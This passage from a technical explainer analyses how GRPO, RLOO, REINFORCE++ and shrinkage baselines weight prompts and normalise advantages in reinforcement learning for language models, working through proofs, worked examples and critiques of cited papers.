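In large groups, a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time gets 2.3 times the weight of one that it solves half the time. The weighting is symmetric around 50%, so a prompt that the model solves 95% of the time gets the same weight as one that it solves 5% of the time.

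GRPO gives very hard and very easy prompts more weight than the true gradient does, but still less than prompts of intermediate difficulty. Liu and colleagues call the extra weight a "question-level difficulty bias". Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, say GRPO and RLOO both concentrate on prompts of intermediate difficulty. The true gradient $\nabla p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is small for very hard and very easy prompts. GRPO replaces this factor with its square root, which shrinks less for these prompts. The 5% prompt's coefficient is 19% of the 50% prompt's without the division and 44% with it.

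The large-group formula exaggerates the effect at group sizes common in practice. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula goes to infinity, but the actual weight can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$. At $G=8$ this limit is 2.65, so no prompt can have more than about 1.43 times the weight of a prompt with $p=0.5$. This is because small groups rarely contain a right answer to a very hard prompt, and groups without one contribute nothing. Bay and Yearick calculate that at $G=8$ a prompt with $p=0.05$ receives only 54% of its large-group update.

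If two prompts with $p=0.5$ and $p=0.05$ have perpendicular gradients of equal length, the true gradient of the average success rate points halfway between them. GRPO turns the expected update towards the harder prompt's gradient by about 21 degrees in the large-group limit and by about 8 degrees at $G=8$. Larger groups make this bias worse, although they reduce most other errors.

Bay and Yearick estimate the total effect of the division on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates measured from 64 answers each by Llama-3.1-8B. They assume that the difference between the scores of right and wrong answers has the same length for every problem. In the large-group limit, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% then receive 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. The share for problems with a success rate between 40% and 60%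 falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. In a simulation with $G=8$, the share for problems below 10% or above 90% rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

That simulation gave each of 6,000 prompts its own one-parameter model. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts averaged a success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Some of this gap may come from step size, since $\sigma$ is never above ½ and dividing by it at least doubles every update at a given learning rate. Because the prompts had separate models, the extra weight on hard prompts also couldn't harm the others.

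### Removing the divisor, or defending it

Liu and colleagues respond by removing the division by the standard deviation. They derive the policy gradient from the expected reward and conclude that neither the standard deviation nor the answer's length belongs in it. They note that normalising advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but usually with one standard deviation for the whole batch, so every prompt has the same divisor. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the shorter wrong answers they report don't show the effect of removing the standard deviation alone.

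Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way of choosing step sizes. The safe length of a step depends on the curvature of the objective, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move. They prove that the curvature of $p$ at the current parameters is at most proportional to the variance, $p(1-p)$, so very easy and very hard prompts allow longer steps. A step must also be safe at the parameters it passes through, and over that neighbourhood their bound on the curvature is proportional to the standard deviation. This second bound is the reason to divide by the standard deviation rather than the variance.

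From this they derive a convergence guarantee that is better than the one for updates without the division if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. The standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so this condition is easy to meet when prompts vary in difficulty. However, a better guarantee doesn't ensure faster training.

The proof assumes exact gradients, one right answer per prompt, and a simple model with fixed features. It also assumes that the features of different prompts are orthogonal, so that training on one prompt neither helps nor harms another. This removes the trade-off behind Liu and colleagues' objection, because giving one prompt more weight doesn't hold back the others. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different prompts were close to orthogonal early in their runs but overlapped more as training went on. They also propose a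 variant, IS-GRPO, that draws prompts in proportion to their current standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, this cancels the division by $\sigma$ and restores the direction of the full gradient.

Dividing by the standard deviation is an imprecise way to help with hard prompts, because it raises the weight of nearly solved prompts equally. Thrampoulidis and colleagues give a general method for choosing weights, in which one picks any increasing function $F$ of the success probability and multiplies each group's leave-one-out update by the derivative of $F$ at the group's success rate. For example, multiplying GRPO's update by the share of wrong answers favours hard prompts and corresponds to the objective $\arcsin\sqrt p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

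Heckel and colleagues tested several weightings that favour only hard prompts. One divides the centred reward by the group's success rate, which makes the coefficient $1-p$. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic puzzles with 16 answers per prompt, starting from a success rate of about 2.5%. Their weightings reached about 80%, while GRPO, RLOO and a weighting with the same coefficient for every prompt all reached about 74%. In two other set-ups, where the model started at 30% to 40%, the choice of weighting made no meaningful difference. Their weightings also lower the probability of every answer in a group where all the answers are wrong, so the gain in the first experiment may not come only from the weights on mixed groups.

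### Standardising leave-one-out advantages gives GRPO

The division also makes the choice between the group mean and the leave-one-out mean irrelevant. The leave-one-out advantages are $G/(G-1)$ times the group-mean advantages, so their standard deviation is also $G/(G-1)$ times as large:

$$\frac{\frac{G}{G-1}(r_i-\bar r)}{\frac{G}{G-1}\,\sigma}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

In the hard group, the leave-one-out advantages are 1 and −1/3, with a standard deviation of 0.577. Dividing by this standard deviation gives 1.73 and −0.58, which are GRPO's advantages. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* standardises leave-one-out advantages in this way, so its training method uses the same advantages as GRPO.

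The factor $G/(G-1)$ cancels within each group, so the two means give the same normalised advantages even when groups differ in size. The cancellation requires dividing by the standard deviation of the group's advantages, or an equivalent rescaling. A program that subtracts the leave-one-out mean but divides by the standard deviation of the raw rewards keeps the factor.

### Can advantages "explode"?

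Hu and colleagues also argue that dividing by the standard deviation destabilises training when all answers in a group get similar rewards, because the standard deviation then approaches zero and the advantage explodes.

The advantage can't explode, because the numerator shrinks along with the divisor. Let $d_i=r_i-\bar r$. The other $G-1$ deviations add up to $-d_i$, so their squares add up to at least $d_i^2/(G-1)$. Therefore

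$$G\sigma^2\;\geq\; d_i^2+\frac{d_i^2}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\,d_i^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{|d_i|}{\sigma}\leq\sqrt{G-1}.$$

The limit is 1.73 at $G=4$, 2.65 at $G=8$ and 7.94 at $G=64$. (Computing the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator instead of $G$ lowers the limit at $G=8$ to 2.47.) An advantage reaches the limit when one answer's reward differs and all the others are tied, as with one right answer among seven wrong ones. In any group with unequal rewards, the average squared advantage is exactly 1, however similar the rewards are.

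Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise in a reward model. Suppose the model gives four answers rewards of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703. Their standardised advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Differences that may be pure noise then affect training as much as large, meaningful ones. A larger constant in the divisor would reduce this effect. The problem is much milder with a checker that returns 0 or 1, because the smallest non-zero standard deviation at $G=8$ is 0.33, so the division can enlarge a centred reward by a factor of at most about 3.

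### The bias proof in the REINFORCE++ paper

Hu and colleagues' proof that GRPO's advantage is biased assumes that each reward in a group is $r_i=\mu(x)+\epsilon_i$, where the $\epsilon_i$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. So $\epsilon_i$ is the ideal advantage of answer $i$. GRPO's advantage is $A_i=(\epsilon_i-\bar\epsilon)/D$, where $D$ is the group's standard deviation. The theorem states that $\mathbb{E}[A_i\mid\epsilon_i]\neq\epsilon_i$, with the average taken over the other answers' rewards. The proof has four steps:

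1. **The numerator.** The other draws average zero, so the expected numerator is $(1-1/G)\,\epsilon_i$. This is only the constant $(G-1)/G$ that comes with the group mean.
2. **The divisor.** The expected squared divisor is
$$\mathbb{E}[D^2\mid\epsilon_i]=\frac{G-1}{G^2}\Big((G-1)\tau^2+\epsilon_i^2\Big).$$
It grows with $\epsilon_i^2$, so an unusually high or low reward increases its own divisor. Hu and colleagues use a series approximation to conclude that the average of $1/D$ also depends on $\epsilon_i$.
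3. **The combination.** They split $A_i$ into a part with $\epsilon_i$ and a part with the sum of the other draws, and argue that the second part averages zero by symmetry. This leaves $(1-1/G)\,\epsilon_i\,\mathbb{E}[1/D\mid\epsilon_i]$.
4. **The contradiction.** For the result to equal $\epsilon_i$, the average of $1/D$ would have to be $G/(G-1)$ for every $\epsilon_i$, but step 2 has shown that it varies.

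Step 3 contains a mistake. The other draws are symmetric around zero, but their contributions don't cancel, because $D$ depends on them too. For example, with $G=2$ and $\epsilon_i=1$, $D$ is 0.25 if the other draw is 0.5 and 0.75 if it is −0.5. At $G=2$ the average of $1/D$ is also infinite. The theorem is still true, and the limit on advantages gives a shorter proof. $A_i$ never exceeds $\sqrt{G-1}$, but a normally distributed $\epsilon_i$ can be arbitrarily large, so the average of $A_i$ can't always equal $\epsilon_i$.

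A more serious weakness is that the test compares $A_i$, which is standardised, with $\epsilon_i$, which isn't. Even standardising with the true mean and standard deviation would give $\epsilon_i/\tau$, which differs from $\epsilon_i$ unless $\tau$ is 1. By this test, REINFORCE++'s own normalised advantages are generally biased too, however large the batch. It would be fairer to test whether the average advantage is proportional to $\epsilon_i$, with the same constant for every prompt.

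The proof also doesn't apply to plain RLOO. Hu and colleagues group RLOO with GRPO as methods that divide by the group's standard deviation, but their formula for RLOO has no divisor. Without one, the average leave-one-out advantage of an answer is exactly $\epsilon_i$, so RLOO passes the test, unlike GRPO.

The divisor still depends on the answer's own reward, and the consequences depend on the kind of reward. With only two possible rewards, the average advantage takes just two values, and only the difference between them affects the expected update. The dependence can therefore change a prompt's weight but not the direction of its gradient, so its only effect is to weight prompts by difficulty.

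With graded rewards, such as those from a reward model, dividing by the group's standard deviation can change the direction of the expected update even for a single prompt. At $G=2$, GRPO gives the better answer +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of the gap between their rewards. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely answers with rewards 0, 1 and 10. Their average advantages under GRPO are −0.67, 0 and 0.67, while their ideal advantages are −3.67, −2.67 and 6.33. The true gradient pushes the answer with reward 1 down almost as hard as the one with reward 0, but GRPO doesn't push it either way on average. In a model with one adjustable parameter per answer, the expected update is about 25 degrees away from the true gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation of a large batch mostly avoids this distortion, because a single answer hardly affects a divisor computed from a thousand rewards.

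## Batch-level normalisation: two procedures and a compromise

Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch gives every prompt the same scale, which removes most of the difficulty weighting in GRPO. Hu and colleagues built REINFORCE++ on this idea, but they use the name for two procedures with different baselines. The basic form compares each answer's reward with the batch mean. The form "with baseline" compares it with the mean of the answer's own group and uses the batch only for the divisor. The second name is confusing because both forms have a baseline.

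### The basic form

This version is for general training on human preferences, where covering many different prompts matters more than having several answers to each. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample one answer to each. A batch of 1,024 answers then covers 1,024 prompts.
2. Give each answer a reward.
3. At each token, take the answer's reward and subtract the KL penalty summed from that token to the end of the answer.
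4. Subtract the batch mean of these numbers and divide by their standard deviation across the batch.
5. Update the model with PPO's clipped objective, possibly several times on the same answers.

Without the penalty, every token of an answer has the same advantage, the reward minus the batch mean, divided by the batch's standard deviation. (An appendix to the paper puts the advantage at zero for every token but the last. That must refer to the reward, since a zero advantage would leave those tokens untrained.)

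The basic form also works with several answers per prompt. It still subtracts the batch mean, so an answer's advantage doesn't depend on which prompt it belongs to.

### The form with baseline

Hu and colleagues recommend this version for multi-step reasoning and tool use:

1. Draw fewer prompts and sample several answers to each. A batch of 1,024 might have 256 prompts with 4 answers each.
2. Give each answer a reward.
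3. Subtract the group mean from each reward.
4. Subtract the batch mean of the results and divide by their standard deviation across the batch.
5. Update the model with the clipped objective and a separate penalty for drifting from the reference copy.

The subtraction in step 4 normally changes nothing, because the centred rewards of each group already add up to zero. It has an effect only if the program averages over tokens instead of answers, which gives long answers more weight.

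The penalty in step 5 is half the squared log-ratio of the model's probability to the reference copy's. Its gradient, the log-ratio times the score, averages to the gradient of the KL divergence. The plain log-ratio would be useless as a separate loss because its gradient is the score, which averages to zero.

Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, trained a model on arithmetic puzzles with a variant they call RLOO++. It subtracts the leave-one-out mean, normalises across the batch, and multiplies the result by 0.3. When all groups are the same size, leave-one-out and group-mean advantages differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation cancels. RLOO++ therefore has the same advantages as REINFORCE++ with baseline, multiplied by 0.3. Multiplying by 0.3 is not quite equivalent to lowering the learning rate, because the loss also has a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which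 the multiplier doesn't shrink.

### Both forms on the running example

The batch of three prompts has a mean reward of 7/12, or 0.58. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.49 before subtracting each group's mean and 0.38 after.

| Prompt | Rewards | Minus batch mean | Basic form | Minus group mean | With baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | (1, 0, 0, 0) | +0.42, −0.58 | +0.85, −1.18 | +0.75, −0.25 | +1.96, −0.65 |
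| Middling | (1, 1, 0, 0) | +0.42, −0.58 | +0.85, −1.18 | ±0.50 | ±1.31 |
| Easy | (1, 1, 1, 1) | +0.42 | +0.85 | 0 | 0 |

In the basic form, every right answer has the same advantage, whether its prompt is hard or easy. The easy prompt's group now contributes to the update, which makes all four of its answers more probable. If the model solves that prompt every time, there is nothing to learn from it, and the update only favours the four sampled right answers over other right answers. These effects cancel on average, so they are noise.

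If the model sometimes fails on the easy prompt, a group of four right answers contributes to the expected gradient under the batch mean. But under either baseline, the prompt's expected gradient is the true one times a constant, so the batch mean doesn't extract more signal from the prompt in total. With the group mean, all of the expected gradient comes from mixed groups, whereas with the batch mean it comes from all groups.

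Hu and colleagues say that the form with baseline works with rewards of either 0 and 1 or −1 and 1, while the basic form works best with −1 and 1. The KL penalty may explain this difference. It is part of the reward in the basic form, and changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles the gap between right and wrong answers, which halves the penalty's relative weight. The normalisation can't explain the difference, because the change doubles both the standard deviation and every distance from the batch mean, so the basic form's advantages stay at +0.85 and −1.18.

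### The batch mean keeps the gradient's direction

The batch mean contains each answer's own reward with weight $1/N$, and the other rewards in it are independent of that answer. Subtracting the batch mean therefore multiplies the expected gradient by $(N-1)/N$, by the same lemma as for the group mean. This factor is 0.917 for the batch of twelve and 0.999 for a batch of 1,024. It is the same for every prompt even if groups differ in size, which is an advantage over the group mean.

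If the program averages over tokens, the weight on an answer's own reward depends on the answer's length, so the lemma no longer applies exactly. The resulting bias is of order $1/N$, which is negligible in a large batch.

Hu and colleagues give a different justification. They argue that the batch's mean and standard deviation approach constants as $N$ grows, so the estimator becomes effectively unbiased. But their argument assumes a single prompt, so all rewards have the same expected value. In a batch of different prompts, the mean approaches the average expected reward over all prompts, which generally differs from $\mu(x)$ for any particular prompt. The basic form's advantages are therefore off by this difference even before division by the standard deviation, however large the batch. If the observed success rates in the example are the true ones, the advantages are 0.42 too high for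 the easy prompt and 0.33 too low for the hard one.

This advantage error doesn't bias the gradient, whose direction is right for any batch of two or more answers, but a larger batch doesn't remove the error. The form with a baseline avoids this problem because its centred rewards average $(G-1)/G$ times the ideal advantage.

### The shared divisor is a varying learning rate

Within one step, every advantage is divided by the same standard deviation, so the division doesn't change the direction of the update. It can still slightly change the direction of the expected update, because the standard deviation differs between batches, and batches with a smaller one get more weight. A very hard or very easy prompt tends to lower the standard deviation of any batch that contains it, which gives its gradient some extra weight.

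The size of this effect depends on the number of prompts. If the batch has only one prompt, the batch standard deviation equals the group standard deviation, and REINFORCE++ with baseline computes the same advantages as GRPO. The table shows the effect for batches with more prompts, where half the prompts have a success probability of 0.05, half have 0.5, and the groups are large.

| Prompts per batch | Weight of a 0.05 prompt relative to a 0.5 prompt |
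|---|---|
| 1 (same as GRPO) | 2.29 |
| 2 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 1.10 |
| 64 | 1.01 |

The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is therefore right that normalising advantages over a batch changes the exact gradient direction, but the change is tiny with 64 prompts. The survey also warns that many programs normalise each minibatch separately, which makes the mean and standard deviation noisier. For these programs, the prompt count to look up in the table is the number per minibatch.

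The remaining effect is a learning rate that varies from step to step. In the basic form with rewards of 0 and 1, the divisor depends only on the share of correct answers in the batch. It multiplies the step by 2 when half the answers are correct and by 3.3 when 10% or 90% are.

In the form with baseline, silent groups lower the divisor because all their centred rewards are zero. Suppose a share $q$ of the groups is mixed, with half the answers right in each, and the other groups are silent. The divisor is then $\tfrac12\sqrt q$, so the advantages in the mixed groups are $\pm 1/\sqrt q$. These are ±1 when every group is mixed, ±2 when a quarter are, and about ±3.2 when a tenth are. As silent groups become more common, the division increases the remaining groups' contribution to the update, which partly makes up for the lost signal but also amplifies their noise.

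Adam largely cancels slow changes of this kind, but not a jump from one batch to the next. In the form with a baseline, halving the divisor also halves the weight of the separate KL penalty relative to the reward.

*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents over several turns of interaction, proves that a divisor which differs between prompts breaks PPO's theoretical guarantee that each ideal update improves the model, even for single-turn tasks. It also proves that a divisor shared by the batch preserves the guarantee, because multiplying the whole clipped objective by one positive number doesn't change which model maximises it.

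### The price of the batch mean

The batch mean doesn't change the gradient's direction, but it can make the gradient estimate much noisier. In a large batch, the batch mean $m$ is nearly constant, so the squared-error formula used to justify $\mu(x)$ as a baseline gives an expected squared advantage, before any division, of $\sigma^2(x)+(\mu(x)-m)^2$, where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the rewards for prompt $x$. The second term comes from using one baseline for prompts of different difficulty, and it adds to the gradient noise roughly in proportion.

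Taking the observed success rates as the true ones, the running example gives:

| Prompt | Variance within the prompt | Cost of the batch mean | Expected squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.188 | 0.111 | 0.299 |
| Middling | 0.250 | 0.007 | 0.257 |
| Easy | 0 | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| Average | 0.146 | 0.097 | 0.243 |

The difference in difficulty accounts for 40% of the total. Averaged over prompts, this contribution is the variance of the prompts' expected rewards, so it depends on how much the training prompts vary in difficulty.

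Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *BASIS*, using a 7-billion-parameter model partway through training on competition mathematics. They sampled 256 answers per prompt to estimate $\mu(x)$ closely, then checked how far each baseline was from that estimate. The standard deviation of the prompts' expected rewards was about 0.21 in the most uniform batches and 0.31 in the most varied. The batch mean's squared error was nearly twice as large in the most varied batches as in the most uniform, close to the factor of 2.2 that the formula predicts. The batch mean was most accurate on prompts of medium difficulty and worst on easy and hard ones. GRPO's and RLOO's baselines showed the opposite pattern, because rewards vary most on prompts the model solves about half the time.

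With rewards of 0 and 1, using the batch mean as the baseline usually makes squared advantages only moderately larger. If the batch mean is 0.5, every squared advantage is 0.25. This equals the average under a perfect baseline for a prompt solved half the time, and is 5.3 times that average for a prompt solved 95% of the time.

Batch normalisation can do far more harm when rewards are graded. In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries and documents so that a search engine would match them better, with a reward between 0 and 1 for the quality of the resulting ranking. Scores differed much more between queries than between rewrites of the same query. After batch normalisation, the rewrites of one query often had all positive or all negative advantages, and training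 produced almost no improvement.

Suppose two rewrites of an easy query score 0.80 and 0.82 and the batch mean is 0.50. Before division, the advantages are 0.30 and 0.32 with the batch mean, and −0.01 and +0.01 with the group mean. Both baselines preserve the difference of 0.02 between the rewrites. But the average squared advantage is 0.096 with the batch mean, almost 1,000 times the 0.0001 with the group mean, and the added noise hides the useful difference. Liu, Li and colleagues could not use GRPO either, because dividing by the group's standard deviation amplified tiny random differences in their rewards. They subtracted the group mean and did not divide.

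Clipping causes another problem when the advantages of all answers to a prompt have the same sign. *SeeUPO* claims that subtracting the batch mean is as harmless as dividing by the batch's standard deviation, but an example in the same paper contradicts this. In the example, a baseline that is 10 too low changes a bad action's advantage from −5 to +5. This does no harm on average in plain policy gradient, because better actions have even larger advantages. But PPO's clipping then stops the bad action's probability from rising more than 20%, instead of limiting how far that probability falls. The batch mean can cause the same reversal with graded rewards, but not with rewards of 0 and 1, because it lies between them and so right answers keep positive advantages.

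### Does comparing answers within a prompt cause overfitting?

Hu and colleagues also object that normalising within a prompt encourages overfitting. They argue that it rewards the model for beating its other answers to the same prompt rather than for being "globally good". They expect the model to overfit simple prompts, where varied rewards are easy to get, and to neglect complex ones.

This argument is wrong when applied to the baseline. The group mean and the batch mean both give the gradient of expected reward, up to a constant factor. The model doesn't control which prompts it receives, so it can only increase its reward on a given prompt by making better answers to that prompt more likely, and comparing those answers with answers to other prompts doesn't change which ones are better.

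The argument is stronger against GRPO's divisor, which does change the objective, though not in the way Hu and colleagues describe. The divisor gives more weight to very hard and nearly solved prompts than to those where rewards vary most. The extra weight on nearly solved prompts could plausibly encourage the model to memorise a small training set.

Hu and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from a run on only 30 competition questions. GRPO scored 95% on the training questions and 0% on new ones, while REINFORCE++ with several answers per prompt scored 71% and 2.5%. The two methods differ in both baseline and divisor, so the result can't show that the within-prompt comparison caused the overfitting. REINFORCE++ had also fitted the training questions less closely, which often reduces overfitting whatever the cause. Hu and colleagues also say that REINFORCE++ with baseline prevents overfitting,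 even though it too compares answers within a prompt.

### A compromise: the shrinkage baseline

A group's mean reward is right on average as an estimate of the prompt's expected reward, but it is noisy when the group is small. The batch mean has little noise, but it is systematically too low for prompts that are easier than average and too high for harder ones. Zeng and colleagues combine the two means.

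Their idea comes from a result by Charles Stein in the 1950s. When estimating three or more averages from normally distributed data, one can always lower the total squared error by pulling the separate estimates towards a common value. Rewards of 0 and 1 aren't normally distributed, so Zeng and colleagues derive their own formula. For answer $j$ to prompt $i$, the baseline is

$$b_{ij}=(1-\lambda)\,\hat\mu_{i}^{-j}+\lambda\,\hat\mu_{-i},$$

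where $\hat\mu_i^{-j}$ is the leave-one-out mean of the prompt's other answers and $\hat\mu_{-i}$ is the mean over all the other prompts.

To find the best $\lambda$, let $v=\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(x)]/(G-1)$ be the expected squared error of the leave-one-out mean, and let $e$ be that of the other prompts' mean. The leave-one-out mean's error averages zero and comes from different answers, so the two errors are uncorrelated. The mixture therefore has an expected squared error of

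$$(1-\lambda)^2v+\lambda^2e.$$

This is a parabola in $\lambda$ with its minimum at

$$\lambda^*=\frac{v}{v+e}.$$

The slope of the error is $-2v$ at $\lambda=0$ and $+2e$ at $\lambda=1$. So if both the leave-one-out mean and the other prompts' mean have some error, mixing a little of either one into the other reduces the error, and the best choice is a mixture. At the minimum, the error is $(1-\lambda^*)v$, so the mixture removes a fraction $\lambda^*$ of the leave-one-out mean's error.

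In a large batch, $e$ is close to $V_\mu$, the variance of $\mu(x)$ across prompts. Zeng and colleagues' formula for a batch of $B$ prompts is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{B-1}{B}\cdot\frac{v}{v+V_\mu}.$$

(The derivation treats the other prompts' means as averages of $G-1$ answers, though they include all $G$. The difference is negligible for large $B$.)

Suppose the model solves half the prompts 30% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. The variance within each prompt is 0.21, and $V_\mu$ is 0.04. With 4 answers per prompt, $v$ is 0.07, so in a large batch $\lambda^*=0.07/0.11$, or about 0.64.

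| Answers per prompt | Error of leave-one-out mean | Error of batch mean | Best $\lambda$ | Error of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.040 | 0.84 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.64 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.43 | 0.017 |
| 16 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.26 | 0.010 |

Of the two pure baselines, the batch mean is more accurate with 2 or 4 answers per prompt, and the leave-one-out mean is more accurate with 8 or 16. The mixture beats both in every row, but its advantage over the leave-one-out mean shrinks as groups grow. Zeng and colleagues measured the same trend on a 4-billion-parameter model, where their baseline's squared error was 39%, 25% and 13% below RLOO's with 2, 4 and 8 answers. The squared distance between the gradient estimate and a precisely measured gradient fell less, by 12.5%, 8.6% and 5.7%.

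### Why leave out twice?

The baseline leaves the current answer out of the group mean and the whole current prompt out of the batch mean. Zeng and colleagues say that a simpler mixture of the full group and batch means would bias the gradient. With a fixed $\lambda$, however, that mixture would only rescale the gradient, because each answer's own reward would have the same weight in its baseline.

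The main risk comes from estimating $\lambda$ from the rewards. If the estimate used the current answer's reward, the baseline's weights would depend on that reward, and the lemma on rescaling would no longer apply. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by using only the other prompts to estimate a separate $\hat\lambda_i$ for each prompt. Every part of the baseline is then independent of the answer, so the expected gradient is exactly right even if the estimate of $\lambda$ is poor.

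For the easy prompt in the running example, the calculation uses only the hard and middling groups. Their means are 0.25 and 0.5, which average 0.375 and have a variance of 0.0156. The estimated noise variance of a group's mean is 0.0625 for the hard group and 0.0833 for the middling one, or 0.0729 on average. So

$$\hat\lambda=\frac23\cdot\frac{0.0729}{0.0729+0.0156}=0.55.$$

The baseline is $0.45\times1+0.55\times0.375=0.66$, which gives each of the four right answers an advantage of +0.34. The group still provides a training signal, but its advantages are smaller than the +0.42 from subtracting the batch mean. For the hard prompt, $\hat\lambda$ is 0.27 and the advantages are +0.80 for right answers and −0.44 for wrong ones. For the middling prompt, $\hat\lambda$ is 0.12 and the advantages are +0.63 and −0.66. The weights differ this much because two other prompts are far too few for a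 reliable estimate.

The estimate $\hat\lambda$ is also systematically too small. Zeng and colleagues estimate $V_\mu$ from the spread of the observed group means, which already includes the sampling noise in those means, so the noise enters the denominator twice. In a large batch, $\hat\lambda$ can't go much above ½, even if all prompts are equally difficult and the best weight is close to 1.

This flaw makes the noise reduction smaller but can't bias the gradient. In the example with success rates of 30% and 70% and 4 answers per prompt, $\hat\lambda$ would be about 0.36 instead of 0.64, and the mixture would remove 52% of the leave-one-out mean's error instead of 64%. The difference may be even smaller in practice. When Zeng and colleagues tried different fixed weights on two kinds of puzzle, the gradient variance was lowest near 0.4, close to the shrinkage weights of 0.43 and 0.41 that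 they report for those puzzles.

### Other ways of borrowing from the batch

*EBPO* (2026) also mixes the group mean with an overall success rate, but its group mean includes the answer's own reward. If the overall rate has a fixed weight of 0.2 and groups have 8 answers, each answer's own reward has a weight of 0.1 in its baseline, so the expected gradient is 0.9 times the true one. This rescaling is harmless as long as the mixing weight is the same for every prompt and doesn't depend on the answer's reward.

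The shrinkage baseline needs at least two answers per prompt, but Gong and colleagues' method, BASIS, works with one. Before training, it samples several answers to each prompt from the starting model to estimate how often that model succeeds. During training, it accounts for the model's improvement by multiplying every prompt's odds of success by the same factor, chosen to fit the rewards in the current batch.

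BASIS then corrects each prompt's estimate using the other prompts' rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, its formula simplifies to

$$b_i=\hat V_i\cdot\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}r_j/(1-\hat V_j)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\hat V_j/(1-\hat V_j)},$$

where $\hat V_i$ is the estimated success rate for prompt $i$. The fraction compares the successes on other prompts with the number expected. If the model does 20% better than expected there, the baseline for prompt $i$ rises by 20%. Unlike the batch mean, this baseline stays low for hard prompts and high for easy ones.

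In Gong and colleagues' measurements, its squared error was 69% below that of REINFORCE++'s batch mean, and also below that of GRPO's group mean with 8 answers per prompt. The comparison counts only the answers sampled during training, not those sampled beforehand. Choosing the common factor from the current batch makes each baseline depend slightly on its own answer's reward, so the gradient may be biased. Gong and colleagues point out that choosing the factor from the previous batch would solve this.

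## Group size: noise, silent groups and the trade against more prompts

With the leave-one-out mean and no divisor, the expected update equals the true gradient for any group of two or more answers. A larger group makes the baseline less noisy but leaves fewer answers for other prompts. In GRPO, the group size $G$ also affects the expected update, because of the divisor.

### What it costs to estimate the baseline

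Let $\mu$ be the model's true expected reward on a prompt and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the rewards around it. The leave-one-out mean $b_i$ averages $G-1$ independent rewards, so its expected value is $\mu$ and its variance is $\sigma^2/(G-1)$. It is also independent of $r_i$, so the two variances add:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i-b_i)^2\big]=\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\,\sigma^2.$$

With a baseline equal to $\mu$, the expected squared advantage would be $\sigma^2$. Estimating the baseline from the other answers doubles this at $G=2$ and adds 33% at $G=4$, 14% at $G=8$, 7% at $G=16$ and 1.6% at $G=64$.

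Squared advantages don't settle how noisy the gradient is, because the answers in a group serve as each other's baselines and their errors are linked. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by writing the leave-one-out update as an average over all pairs of answers:

$$\hat g=\binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(s_i-s_j)(r_i-r_j),$$

where $s_i$ is the score of answer $i$. Each pair pushes the model towards the answer with the higher reward and away from the other one, and a pair with equal rewards contributes nothing. In the hard group (1, 0, 0, 0), three of the six pairs contribute.

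Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic, and Wassily Hoeffding worked out its theory in 1948. His decomposition splits the update into two uncorrelated parts:

$$\hat g=\frac1G\sum_i s_i(r_i-\mu)\;-\;\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}s_i(r_j-\mu).$$

The first part is the update of an "oracle", an imaginary trainer that knows $\mu$. The second averages zero and comes entirely from the error in the baseline. Zhou and colleagues prove that the oracle's squared error is of order $1/G$ and that the second part adds only a term of order $1/G^2$. Multiplying out the double sum gives the exact value of that term:

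$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g-\nabla J\|^2=\frac{V}{G}+\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2+\|\nabla J\|^2}{G(G-1)},$$

where $V$ is the variance of a single oracle term $s_i(r_i-\mu)$.

This simplifies further for rewards of 0 and 1. If the squared length of the score is uncorrelated with the reward, and the gradient is small compared with the noise, then $V$ is close to $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$. The total error is then about $V/(G-1)$, the same as the oracle's error with $G-1$ answers. Not knowing $\mu$ is therefore roughly equivalent to losing one answer per group, which is half the answers at $G=2$ and an eighth at $G=8$.

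Zhou and colleagues measured these errors on 500 integer arithmetic questions. They compared an update with no baseline, an update with the leave-one-out mean, and the oracle update. The models were Qwen2.5-0.5B, its instruction-tuned version, and the instruction-tuned version with worked examples in the prompt. Using no baseline gave the largest error at every group size from 4 to 64. The leave-one-out update was close to the oracle at $G=8$, as the formula predicts, and almost indistinguishable from it at 32 and 64. They computed the gradient over the same 500 questions each time, so the experiment tests the noise from sampling answers but not from sampling prompts.

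### More answers or more prompts

Prompts differ in their gradients, so a batch with few prompts gives a noisy estimate even if every prompt's own gradient is exact. For a batch of $B$ prompts, Zhou and colleagues write the squared error as

$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG^2}.$$

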